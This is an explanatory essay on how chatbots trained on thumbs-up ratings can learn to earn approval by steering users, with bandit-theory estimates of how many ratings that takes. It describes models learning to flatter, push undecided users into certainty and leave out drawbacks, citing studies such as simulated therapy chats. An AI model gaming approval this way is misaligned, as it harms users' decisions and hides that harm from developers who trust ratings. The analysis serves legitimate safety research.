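# How much an optimizer can learn about steering users from binary ratings

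## The learning loop: ratings, training and two ways to earn approval

Many chatbots show a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each answer. The company that runs the chatbot can use the clicks to count complaints or compare two versions of its product. It can also use them to train the model to give more answers like the ones people approved of. This training is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

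Approval can rise because answers have become more useful, or because they have become better at satisfying users by flattering them or changing what they believe or want. How soon training produces the second kind of improvement depends on how much information the binary ratings carry.

Suppose a user writes that they are thinking of quitting their job and asks whether they should. The model tends to answer in one of three ways. A candid answer gives the arguments for and against, points out that the user has not mentioned any savings, and leaves the decision open. A second kind of answer is much the same but adds mild flattery about the user's courage and good judgment. A third persuades the undecided user to feel certain. Suppose also that the candid answer earns a thumbs-up 60% of the time, the flattering one 65%, and the persuasive one 80%. The case and its rates are invented for illustration.

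Flattery, certainty and candor are strategies, or recurring ways of responding that training can make more or less frequent. The approval gap between two strategies is the difference between their thumbs-up rates. The gap is 5 percentage points between flattery and candor and 20 between certainty and candor.

### Once around the loop

The loop begins with a policy, the model's rule for choosing responses. Lambert (2025) explains the idea with a thermostat in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The thermostat reads the room temperature, switches the heater on or off, and receives a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. Its policy is the rule for setting the switch based on the temperature. A language model's policy is the same kind of rule on a far larger scale, giving a probability to every possible answer to any prompt. For the question about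 the job, a policy might answer candidly 70% of the time, flatter 25% of the time and push towards certainty 5% of the time.

After the model responds, the user can give a binary rating, which is a yes-or-no signal such as a thumbs-up, a heart or an accepted suggestion. Most responses receive no rating, and the share that do is called the rating rate. Users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages, or roughly a thousand per million, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

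Next, the ratings become a reward, the number that training pushes up. The direct way is to score a response 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. But training often needs scores for many new answers that no user has seen, so developers tend to use a reward model, a second model that learns from the collected ratings to predict how a person would rate an answer. Han and colleagues trained theirs on a million examples to estimate the probability of a heart. In the job example, a reward model with enough data would give the candid answer a score near 0.6 and the certainty answer a score near 0.8. Training then uses the model's predictions, including their errors, in place of users' ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a looser arrangement for chatbots in production, which uses predicted thumbs-ups only as extra scores for ranking candidate answers.

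The update then makes high-reward responses more probable. If training optimized only for reward, the model could drift into text that scores well but reads badly. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy, typically measured by KL divergence, which is a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as the new policy puts weight on answers that the old one rarely gave. If the 70/25/5 split becomes 3/5/92, for example, the divergence is about 2.5. Lambert describes much of the research on RLHF as a question of how best to use a "KL budget".

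Finally the developer releases the new version, the next users rate its answers, and the loop starts again.

### Learning from thumbs that come alone

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't fit standard RLHF well, because it learns from comparisons in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut that skips the reward model, also learns from pairs. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a prompt, one answer and a label that marks the answer as desirable or undesirable.

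KTO trains the model directly on labeled answers, without a separate reward model. For each answer, it computes how much more probable the answer is now than under the starting model. It compares this change with the policy's average drift from the starting model, measured as a KL divergence. Training then pushes desirable answers above that average and undesirable ones below it. The push weakens for answers already far above or below the average, which limits the damage from badly mislabeled examples but may also mean the model learns little from difficult, correctly labeled ones.

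Ethayarajh and colleagues expected single labels to be a weaker signal than pairs, but hoped that labels would make up for it by being cheaper and more plentiful. On models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO even when both learned from the same data, with the pairs split into single answers for KTO. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with KTO still outperformed its DPO counterpart after the researchers discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples. A developer who has only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings therefore has enough to train on.

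In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used KTO to train a model in repeated rounds, with simulated users in place of real ones. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version of the model, kept those with especially high or low ratings, and ran KTO on them.

### The bandit view

Mathematicians study a simplified version of this problem, called a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one option and sees only that option's reward. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines that look alike but pay differently, and can learn about a machine only by playing it. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives the example of a news site that picks a headline for each new visitor and observes whether the visitor clicks. The site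 never finds out whether that visitor would have clicked on a different headline. Similarly, a thumbs-up on the candid answer about the job gives no direct information about what this user would have thought of the other two.

Lambert points out that ordinary RLHF has this one-step structure. Each prompt gets one response and one reward, and the response does not determine the next prompt. Training on pairs corresponds to a variant called the dueling bandit. In this variant, as Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* explains, the learner picks two options at a time and sees only which one wins.

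The bandit view lets us put a number on how fast training can find this out. That number is the sample complexity, which is how many observations a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence. For the job question, it is how many thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings it takes to be, say, 95% sure that certainty earns more approval than candor. It depends heavily on the size of the approval gap. Similarly, a couple of dozen tosses are enough to detect the bias in a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, while a coin that lands heads 51% of the time takes thousands.

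### Serving and steering

The candid answer earns its 60% by meeting the user's existing wish for sound advice about a hard decision. This is serving, which means earning a good rating by meeting the beliefs, needs and preferences that the user already has. The other two answers earn part of their approval by steering, which means changing or exploiting the user's beliefs or preferences. Serving can also change beliefs. A user who learns that their contract requires three months' notice has a new belief, and that is why the answer was useful. In steering, the flattery or the changed belief itself raises the rating, whether or not the user is better informed.

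Some steering relies on desires the user already has. The mildly flattering answer appeals to the user's wish to think well of their own judgment. Williams and colleagues created a much more extreme case in simulated therapy chats. Their simulated users began with a strong desire to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings to a chatbot that supported it.

Steering can also earn approval by changing the user. In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, users were undecided about whether to try something harmful. Those who tried it had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. During training, the chatbot began to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup does not realistically represent users in general.

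*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a more everyday example. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. If the assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health may satisfy her more than reminding her of them. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. Her satisfaction is sincere, but the assistant's behavior has changed the standard by which she judges it. Carroll and colleagues think the Alice who made the original request might have been horrified, and they find no straightforward rule for deciding whether her earlier or later standard should count.

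The certainty strategy in the job example belongs to this second kind, and it does not require a false statement. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) analyzes a perfectly rational user whose assistant picks examples to fit the user's current hypothesis, instead of drawing them from the world at large as an unbiased source would. Such a user is likely to grow more and more confident in a wrong hypothesis. An assistant that mentions only people who quit and did well could have the same effect on someone already leaning towards quitting.

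### Selection is enough

An incentive can lead a model to steer users without anyone intending it, if the model's answers vary and training favors the ones with better ratings. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) separates incentive from intent. A system has an incentive for a behavior when that behavior would increase its reward in training. Intent requires reasoning or planning about how the behavior serves an objective.

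Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out this selection step for an idealized learner, one that finds the exact optimum between reward and KL penalty. The result is a simple reweighting:

new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

Here β is the strength of the optimization (the weaker the KL penalty, the higher the β), and Z is whatever constant makes the new probabilities add up to one. With the invented approval rates as rewards and the 70/25/5 policy as the starting point, the formula gives these shares:

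| Strategy | Thumbs-up rate | Share before training | Share at β = 10 | Share at β = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 60% | 70% | 47% | 3% |
| Mildly flattering | 65% | 25% | 28% | 5% |
| Talks the user into certainty | 80% | 5% | 25% | 92% |

Average approval rises from 62% to 66% under the gentler setting and to 79% under the stronger one. On a dashboard this would look like steady improvement. The formula has a term for the rating an answer receives but none for the answer's effect on the user. Mild flattery becomes slightly more common at first, then nearly disappears because a strategy with a higher rating replaces it.

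Shapira and colleagues prove that, in general, a behavior becomes more frequent exactly when it correlates positively with the weighting factor e^(β × reward) among the old policy's answers. The same mathematics implies that a strategy with zero probability stays at zero, and that a policy that almost always behaves one way provides little variation to select from.

In practice the starting probability can be very low. Williams and colleagues began with a safety-trained model that behaved almost entirely well in most of their settings, and their method explored only by random sampling. The model still learned harmful strategies within a few rounds. The idealized formula also assumes that the rewards are known exactly, whereas a real learner must estimate them from a limited number of noisy binary ratings.

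The calculation depends on the order of the three invented rates, and there is evidence for part of that order. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than the alternative. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up at above-average rates to conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort their beliefs, value judgments or actions.

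The most recent test gave more mixed results. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had about 400 people either discuss policy questions or revise emails with one of four versions of the same assistant. People found the version told to put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, which fits the earlier result that candor ranked last. But the two openly sycophantic versions scored no better than the default. One reason may be that the default was already quite agreeable, siding with the user's stated view 72% of the time on one benchmark.

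The 80% figure for certainty has the least evidence behind it. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between the versions in how often people changed their opinions, so their study was poorly suited to showing how people rate an assistant that has changed their minds. They did find that people who talked with the accuracy-first version were more likely to end up less sure of their opinions than people who talked with the default.

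## What a thumbs-up records and what it leaves out

A thumbs-up records that a person approved of an answer when they rated it, but not why they approved or what happened afterward. With millions of ratings, the developer of a popular chatbot can tell which strategy earns more approval, but those ratings may give no indication of whether the strategy serves users or steers them.

### Same ratings, different users

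Take the question about quitting a job again, and imagine 100 people who ask it. Suppose we somehow knew how each of them would rate the candid answer and the one that pushes for certainty. In this first invented group, the people who prefer certainty have already done their thinking:

| Users | Candid answer | Certainty answer | What lies behind the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Up | Up | Either answer is useful to them |
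| 20 | Down | Up | They have savings and a new job offer, and wanted a clear recommendation |
| 20 | Down | Down | They wanted help with a resignation letter |

The second group is less fortunate:

| Users | Candid answer | Certainty answer | What lies behind the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Up | Up | They will stay in their jobs whatever the answer |
| 40 | Down | Up | They have no savings; the answer talks them into quitting, and they feel relieved |
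| 20 | Up | Down | They notice the pressure and resent it |

In both groups, the candid answer gets 60 thumbs-ups and the one that sounds certain gets 80. In the first group, the certain answer leaves 20 people better off and nobody worse off, but in the second it pushes 40 people into a decision they can't afford.

A chatbot normally shows each user one answer, so the ratings reveal only the 60% and 80% figures. Showing both answers to the same people would distinguish these two groups, because only the second includes anyone who prefers the candid answer. But a third group could have the numbers in the first table and the motives of the second group, and showing both answers would not distinguish it from the first group.

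Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, makes the problem exact:

odds of steering after the ratings = odds before × (probability of these ratings if steering ÷ probability of these ratings if serving)

When the two explanations predict the same distribution of ratings, the fraction in brackets equals 1, whatever the ratings are. Someone who starts at even odds is still at even odds after a million ratings. But the estimate of the 80% approval rate keeps improving, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points after 1,000 ratings and less than 0.1 after a million. In statistical terms, the data identify the approval rate, which is all that training needs, but not the reason for it.

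The argument depends on the two distributions being the same. Real ratings come attached to conversations, which can contain clues, such as a user mentioning that they have no savings. But using that clue requires some view about what is good for a person without savings, which the rating doesn't include.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a related problem within a single person. A party guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, and the host is deciding whether to refill it. The host can't tell whether the guest loves chips or hopes someone will take the bowl away, because the guest's behavior is the same in both cases.

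Their model of an online platform divides the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2", and treats system 2's preferences as what the user really wants. The user goes through a stream of items. If an item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. To see what follows, suppose that each item is worth 2 to system 2 until it has had enough and nothing after that, and that each item costs 1 in time. The averages below come from the model with these invented values:

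| | Chance that an item hooks system 1 | Items system 2 wanted | Extra items | Session length | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50% | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| After adding more worthwhile content | 50% | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| After adding more tempting content | 80% | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |

Either change makes sessions 50% longer, but one nearly doubles the benefit to the user and the other removes most of it. If the chance of hooking system 1 rises a little further, to about 86%, the net value falls below zero. A user who can foresee this stops visiting, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey".

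In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the platform wants to make users happy but mistakes long sessions for happiness. Rating an answer takes more thought than scrolling to the next video, so a thumbs-up probably reflects system 2, the user's deliberate thinking, more than session length does. The user still has to judge on the spot, though. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms could use even small amounts of additional data to work out which content users value on reflection and which they consume on impulse.

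### When approval and benefit come apart

Ratings could in principle be ambiguous and still follow benefit closely in practice. Experiments that measure both suggest that they often don't.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, examines AI advice about personal conflicts. It found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. One used hypothetical disputes. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, people had agreed that the user was in the wrong in these disputes, but GPT-4o had taken a different view. In another experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

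A single interaction with a sycophantic model left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted that model more and were more eager to use it again, which fits the higher quality ratings they gave it. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior* reports that the effect stayed the same when the researchers made the chatbot warmer and more informal, so a friendly style was not the cause. Participants often described the flattering models as fair and honest, and people who mistake flattery for a neutral opinion can't lower its rating for being flattery.

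These experiments measured intentions after a brief exchange and did not follow the relationships afterward. Whether someone owes an apology is also partly a matter of opinion. The hypothetical disputes are stronger evidence in this respect because the researchers had other people's verdicts for comparison.

Useful features can also lose approval. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 people write two professional briefs with help from GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about hybrid work at a client company. About half the participants wrote their first brief with an assistant that made them plan before it wrote anything. They answered questions in one panel about who would read the brief and what it should achieve, and the next panel offered ways to analyze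 the problem and structure the text. Everyone used the ordinary assistant for the second brief.

The planners wrote slightly better briefs, by 0.29 standard deviations on the first and 0.21 on the second, when the panels were no longer there. About three days later, 65% of the planners could recall the topic of the first brief, compared with 46% of the others. Yet the planners rated the AI as less helpful and the work as more demanding than the others did.

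Someone who wanted to finish quickly could sensibly call the ordinary assistant more helpful, since planning raised the average time on the first brief from 16 minutes to 28 and the improvement came to less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. The study also has weaknesses. Kewenig and colleagues did not preregister it, they used GPT-5.4 to grade the briefs, and only about half of the participants came back for the recall test. Still, a developer who had only the helpfulness scores would have dropped the panels without learning that they improved the work.

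In the study by Naveed and Fain, ratings did not reflect a much larger difference between the models. They tested their four assistants on factual questions, with a simulated user who kept pressing for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version was right 82% of the time, the default 60%, and the most sycophantic 9%. Yet the accuracy-first version satisfied participants least. The tasks gave participants little chance to discover the difference, so their ratings could hardly reflect it. Those who revised emails, for example, ended up with writing of similar quality whichever assistant they had.

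### Half a million rated conversations

Recruited participants may not behave like people with problems of their own. Sharma and colleagues studied Claude's actual users and three ways a conversation could disempower them: by distorting their picture of reality, replacing their own value judgments, or taking over actions that should express their values. Confirming someone's delusion about a government plot is a severe case of the first. The researchers mostly measured the potential for such harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a person really values or what they do afterwards.

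Claude Haiku 4.5 set aside irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's grade, though this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Of 1.5 million conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025, 0.076%, or about one in 1,300, showed severe potential for distorting reality. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

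For the ratings, Sharma and colleagues turned to a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They calculated the share of thumbs-ups for each kind of distortion and compared it with the share across the whole sample:

| Kind of distortion | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had actually happened |
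|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

The signs that someone had acted against their values often included expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me" from people who had sent messages drafted by the AI, so low ratings for those conversations are unsurprising. The sign of a distorted belief was that the user had come to hold it. In the December conversations, most such users went on believing, so they had no complaint to register. Some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators.

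This evidence is observational. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. People who look for validation may rate answers more generously in general. Personal topics might also get higher ratings, but the pattern held within every domain, which makes that explanation less likely.

Developers seldom train on thumbs ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a reward model trained on people's choices between answers. Anthropic had trained this one to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses. The researchers wrote 360 conversations designed to lead a model to disempower the user, and generated 32 answers to each. They then used the preference model to select the best answer from larger and larger samples, which imitates stronger optimization. The share of disempowering answers hardly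 changed, so selecting with the preference model neither favored them noticeably, as the thumbs data appeared to, nor made them much rarer.

One of the researchers' examples shows how hard it can be to distinguish serving a user from disempowering them. A tired user who has not eaten and has a report due at five o'clock asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One answer orders the user to eat now and then work for 45 minutes. The other also recommends eating first but leaves the decision to the user. The preference model scored the first at 0.84 and the second at −0.14. The researchers' grader classified the first as disempowering, but it arguably served the user, because it did exactly what they had asked.

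### Who rates, and when

So far the argument has treated raters as if they were a fair sample of users. At Meta, where about one message in a thousand received a heart, that would be a bold assumption. Let *a* be the share of users who approve of an answer, *u* the chance that an approving user clicks, and *d* the chance that a disapproving one does. Then:

share of thumbs-ups among ratings = *a* × *u* ÷ (*a* × *u* + (1 − *a*) × *d*)

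Suppose that 1% of satisfied users and 2% of dissatisfied users click. The candid answer, which satisfies 60% of users, scores 43%, and the certainty answer, which satisfies 80%, scores 67%. Both scores understate satisfaction, but the ranking is still correct because the click rates are the same for both answers. A bland answer that satisfies only 50% of users, but leaves the rest so indifferent that just 0.5% of them click, also scores 67%, well above the candid answer. Training on these ratings would therefore reward keeping dissatisfied users quiet as well as satisfying them, and a larger sample of the same raters would not fix this.

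The mix of raters can also change over time. In the rated Claude conversations, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. One possibility is that better models make fewer basic mistakes, so the data contains fewer complaints about them and a larger share of personal conversations.

A thumbs-up also leaves out harm that appears after the rating. If a chatbot talks someone into quitting their job, they may click thumbs-up that afternoon and run out of money months later. By then they are unlikely to go back and change the rating. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), by researchers at eBay and the institute ICSI, examined 40 products and found that 32 let users give feedback, most commonly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Most of these feedback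 tools asked about general satisfaction or bugs, and a question about satisfaction is easiest to answer before anything has gone wrong. Asking later would catch some of the regret but would do little for people who never discover that they were misled.

People can also judge answers by a different standard when asked to think further ahead. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) studied people who bring subjective personal questions to chatbots. Participants compared a model's usual answers with those of a retrained version. Some judged them as they normally would, and others with self-discovery in mind. The results suggested that current models suit people's immediate preferences but may not suit longer-term goals such as learning to reason independently. A thumbs button doesn't specify which standard to use, and most people presumably rate by their immediate preferences.

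### What ratings get right

Much of what people ask a chatbot to do is easy to check. Users can see when code crashes or a summary leaves out half the document, and a thumbs-down in those cases marks a real failure. Software development made up about 40% of the Claude conversations from December 2025. In work like that, users are less likely to approve of a response that doesn't help them, though they can still give a thumbs-up to code with a hidden bug.

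User feedback can reveal faults that an AI judge overlooks. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared models' attempts to improve flawed answers with and without user feedback. With feedback, the models made more changes to facts, completeness and logic relative to changes in style, and they failed to improve the answer less often. An AI judge comparing the results tended to miss this difference and favor stylistic edits. Detailed feedback helped most, but weaker versions were also useful. A bare thumbs-down is among the weakest forms of feedback because the model has to guess what went wrong.

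Ratings can also capture wishes that people don't mention in surveys. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they valued in AI responses with what they actually rewarded. Length carried the most weight in what they rewarded, although the survey had never asked about it. People's stated priorities added no detectable information about how they would weigh length, but their concrete requests did. Those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded length less. A long answer helps someone who wants detail, but it can also easily win approval from someone who only takes length as a sign of care, and a thumbs-up doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

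## How many ratings it takes to tell two strategies apart

Suppose a developer collects 20 ratings of the candid answer about the job and 20 of the one that pushes for certainty. If their true approval rates are 60% and 80%, the candid answer gets 12 thumbs-ups on average and the other gets 16. Chance can easily move either count by two, and about one time in ten the candid answer does at least as well. If the developer compared the candid answer with the flattering one instead, the average counts would be 12 and 13, and the result would be close to a coin toss.

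### The basic count

An approval rate measured from *n* ratings has a typical error, called the standard error, of √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), where *p* is the true rate. For the difference between two measured rates, with *n* ratings of each strategy, the standard error is √((*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ *n*). Because this error shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, halving it takes four times as many. A gap half as large therefore needs four times as many ratings to show up equally clearly, and in general the number needed grows as one over the squared gap.

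How far the gap should stand out from the error is a matter of convention. A common choice is a 5% chance of announcing a difference when none exists, and an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting the expected gap when it does exist. The first condition requires an observed difference of at least 1.96 standard errors. The second puts the true gap another 0.84 above that line, for a total of 2.80. Setting the gap equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives:

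ratings per strategy = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

For the candid and flattering answers, this is 7.85 × 0.4675 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,470. For the candid and certainty answers, it is 7.85 × 0.40 ÷ 0.04, or about 79. A gap four times as large needs about a nineteenth of the ratings. The last column below shows how many responses a developer must send out to collect those ratings if users rate one response in a thousand, roughly the rate at which Meta's users gave hearts:

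| Approval rates | Ratings per strategy | Responses per strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 79 | 79,000 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,470 | 1.47 million |
| 60% and 61% | 37,500 | 37.5 million |

The formula treats every rating as independent, but one person may leave several, and a thousand ratings from a few users provide less information than one rating each from a thousand people. In *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) simulated users with about five sessions each and success rates that averaged 60% in one group and 65% in the other. The standard formula, with a slightly different estimate of the noise, gave a sample size of 1,472 sessions per group. The test needed 2,246 because some users succeed more often than others. When the researchers kept to 1,472 by recruiting fewer users, the rate of false alarms rose from 5% to 11%. At Apple, where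 they work, a test planned for one week turned out to need four.

A company planning a test has to decide how small a gap is worth finding. When there are no earlier results, *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation and Measurement* (2024) recommends the smallest effect that would matter in practice. Training has no such cutoff, and it doesn't require 95% confidence before changing the model. After 100 ratings of each, the flattering answer is ahead of the candid one about three times in four, so an update based on those ratings would usually favor the flattering answer. The table shows how many ratings it takes for the direction to become reliable, but many small updates that favor the higher-rated answer more often than not can add up well before then.

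The table also assumes that each strategy gets the same number of ratings, but the policy in the running example gives the candid answer 70% of the time and the certainty answer only 5%. At those shares, the same test needs about 700 ratings in all, of which only about 35 are for the certainty answer. Comparing candor with flattery, which has a 25% share, takes about 3,900 ratings. If the certainty answer appeared only once in 10,000 responses, comparing it with candor would take more than 300,000 ratings, or over 300 million responses. So how often a pretrained model already produces a strategy can matter as much as the size of the gap.

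### When silence counts as a zero

Multiplying by a thousand works if the developer sets unrated responses aside. That isn't possible with hearts, because there is no opposite button. Han and colleagues labeled every response 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. Each response then counts as an observation, but most carry almost no information.

Suppose one strategy earns a heart on 0.10% of messages and another on 0.11%. The formula gives about 1.65 million responses per strategy, from which the first would collect about 1,650 hearts and the second about 1,810. The difference of 165 is 2.8 times its standard error of 59, as the convention requires. Telling the two apart therefore takes one or two thousand hearts per strategy, and millions of responses are needed mainly because hearts are so rare.

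Treating silence as zero wastes information when users can give a thumbs-down, because it lumps thumbs-downs together with unrated responses. If users rate one response in a thousand, the 60% and 65% strategies get thumbs-ups on 0.060% and 0.065% of responses. Telling those rates apart takes about 3.9 million responses per strategy, compared with 1.47 million for a developer who analyzes only the rated ones. Treating silence as zero also mixes approval with willingness to rate, so an answer that prompts more people to rate can collect more thumbs-ups even if a smaller share of its raters approve.

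The same ambiguity arises when rewards arrive late. In *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* (2020), a zero can mean that an option earned nothing or that its reward hasn't arrived yet, so an option with slower rewards looks worse than it is. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (2021) also covers "packet loss", where some feedback never arrives. This happens with ratings when a user likes an answer but closes the window without rating it.

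A large chatbot has enough traffic to reach any of these numbers. In a live test, Han and colleagues gave each of three versions of their model at least a million prompts. That is enough to detect a rise in the rate of heart reactions from 0.10% to about 0.113%. The researchers also deliberately raised the share of hearts in their reward model's million training examples to 10%. If those 100,000 hearts were all different, they came from roughly 100 million messages.

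### A floor under every method

A better method can reduce these counts, but there is a limit. To see why, suppose the learner already knows that the candid answer gets a thumbs-up 60% of the time and wants to know whether the rate for the flattering answer is 60% or 65%. Each thumbs-up for the flattering answer is 65/60, or about 1.08, times as likely if its true rate is 65% as if it is 60%. Each thumbs-down is 35/40, or 0.875, times as likely. The product of these factors, one for each rating, measures how strongly the ratings support 65% over 60%.

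If the true rate is 65%, the logarithm of that product grows by 0.0053 per rating on average. This average is the KL divergence between the two distributions of ratings. It is the same quantity that measures how far a policy has moved from its starting point, and here it measures how much a single thumb reveals. The number of ratings needed to bring the chance of error down to a chosen level is roughly:

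ratings = ln(1 ÷ error) ÷ KL divergence

At 5% error, this gives about 570 ratings for a rate of 65%. For 80%, where each rating contributes 0.092, it gives about 33. When the two rates are close, the KL divergence is approximately the squared gap divided by 2*p*(1 − *p*), so the number of ratings again grows with the inverse square of the gap. It grows much more slowly as the allowed error shrinks. Cutting the error from 5% to 0.1% multiplies the count by only 2.3.

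Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved a bound of this kind for a learner that is meant to collect as much reward as possible. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, proved one for a learner that only has to name a good option at the end. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, sharpened the second result. Their bound covers any method that, without knowing either rate beforehand, names the better of two options at least 95% of the time, whatever the true rates are. Such a method needs on average at least 1,590 ratings in total to tell a 60% rate from a 65% rate, and at least 88 to tell 60% from 80%.

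The plain test above uses about 2,940 and 157 ratings. The two guarantees are not identical, but the plain test is within about a factor of two of the best possible method. A companion paper, *On the Complexity of A/B Testing* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014), found that with binary feedback a learner gains little by showing one option more often than the other. Stopping as soon as the result looks clear is also not expected to save ratings on average, unless the two rates are known in advance and the learner only has to work out which belongs to which option.

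They also warn against looking at the gap alone when both rates are close to 0 or 1. If two strategies get hearts on 0.10% and 0.11% of responses, the gap is a hundredth of a percentage point, and detecting it takes 1.65 million responses per strategy. The same gap near 50% would take about 390 million, because very rare events produce much less random variation.

### Choosing among many strategies

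A chatbot can vary its answers in far more than two ways. Mannor and Tsitsiklis studied how many tosses it takes to find a coin within ε of the best among many coins with unknown biases. Suppose one coin is slightly better than fair and all the others are fair. If one of the fair coins were secretly improved to become the best, someone who tossed it only a few times would see much the same results as before and still choose the wrong coin. To rule out this possibility, they must toss every coin on the order of (1/ε²) × log(1/error) times, so the total number of tosses grows in proportion to the number of coins.

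That is an unfavorable case. In general, each weaker strategy needs a number of ratings roughly proportional to one over the squared gap between its approval rate and the best strategy's, so clearly bad strategies drop out early and close rivals take up most of the ratings. Kaufmann and colleagues' bound implies that a learner that must find the single best strategy needs at least about 94 ratings in total to choose the certainty answer from the original three. Adding a fourth strategy with an approval rate of 79% raises that minimum to about 13,900.

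Nearly all of the extra ratings go into telling an 80% approval rate from a 79% one. If the added strategy is just another way of pushing people towards certainty, the learner doesn't need to make that distinction, because both versions beat candor by about 20 points and choosing the worse one lowers approval by only one point. A model can therefore learn that steering raises approval long before it learns which form of steering raises it most.

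Mannor and Tsitsiklis show that prior knowledge also reduces the number of flips needed. If the learner knows the whole list of biases but not which coin has which, the number falls from on the order of (*n*/ε²) × log(1/error) to (1/ε²) × (*n* + log(1/error)), where *n* is the number of coins. With many coins, extra certainty then adds almost nothing to the total.

### Learning while serving users

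A company running a live product may prefer to shift users towards the leading strategy as the evidence comes in. The usual measure of success is then regret, the reward lost while learning compared with always using the best strategy. Lai and Robbins proved that for any method that does reasonably well whatever the true rates are, regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of trials. Over *n* trials, such a method has to try each inferior strategy about ln(*n*) ÷ KL times.

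They also constructed a rule that reaches this limit. It tracks the option with the best average so far and computes an optimistic estimate for each of the others, the highest rate still plausible given its results. It tries another option only when that option's estimate is at least as high as the leader's average. The estimate rises slowly while an option goes untested, so the rule keeps returning to it, but less and less often.

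With the invented approval rates, the limit works out as follows:

| Rated responses | Candid answers tried | Flattering answers tried | Thumbs-ups lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 132 | 227 | 60 |
| 1 billion | 198 | 340 | 91 |

The theorem describes what happens as *n* becomes very large, so these figures are approximate, but they show that an ideal learner settles on one strategy quickly. It uses the certainty answer in all but about 360 of the first million rated responses, and loses only about 30 more thumbs-ups over the next 999 million. Regret measures only lost approval, so when steering is the highest-rated strategy, a learner with low regret gives candid answers to almost nobody.

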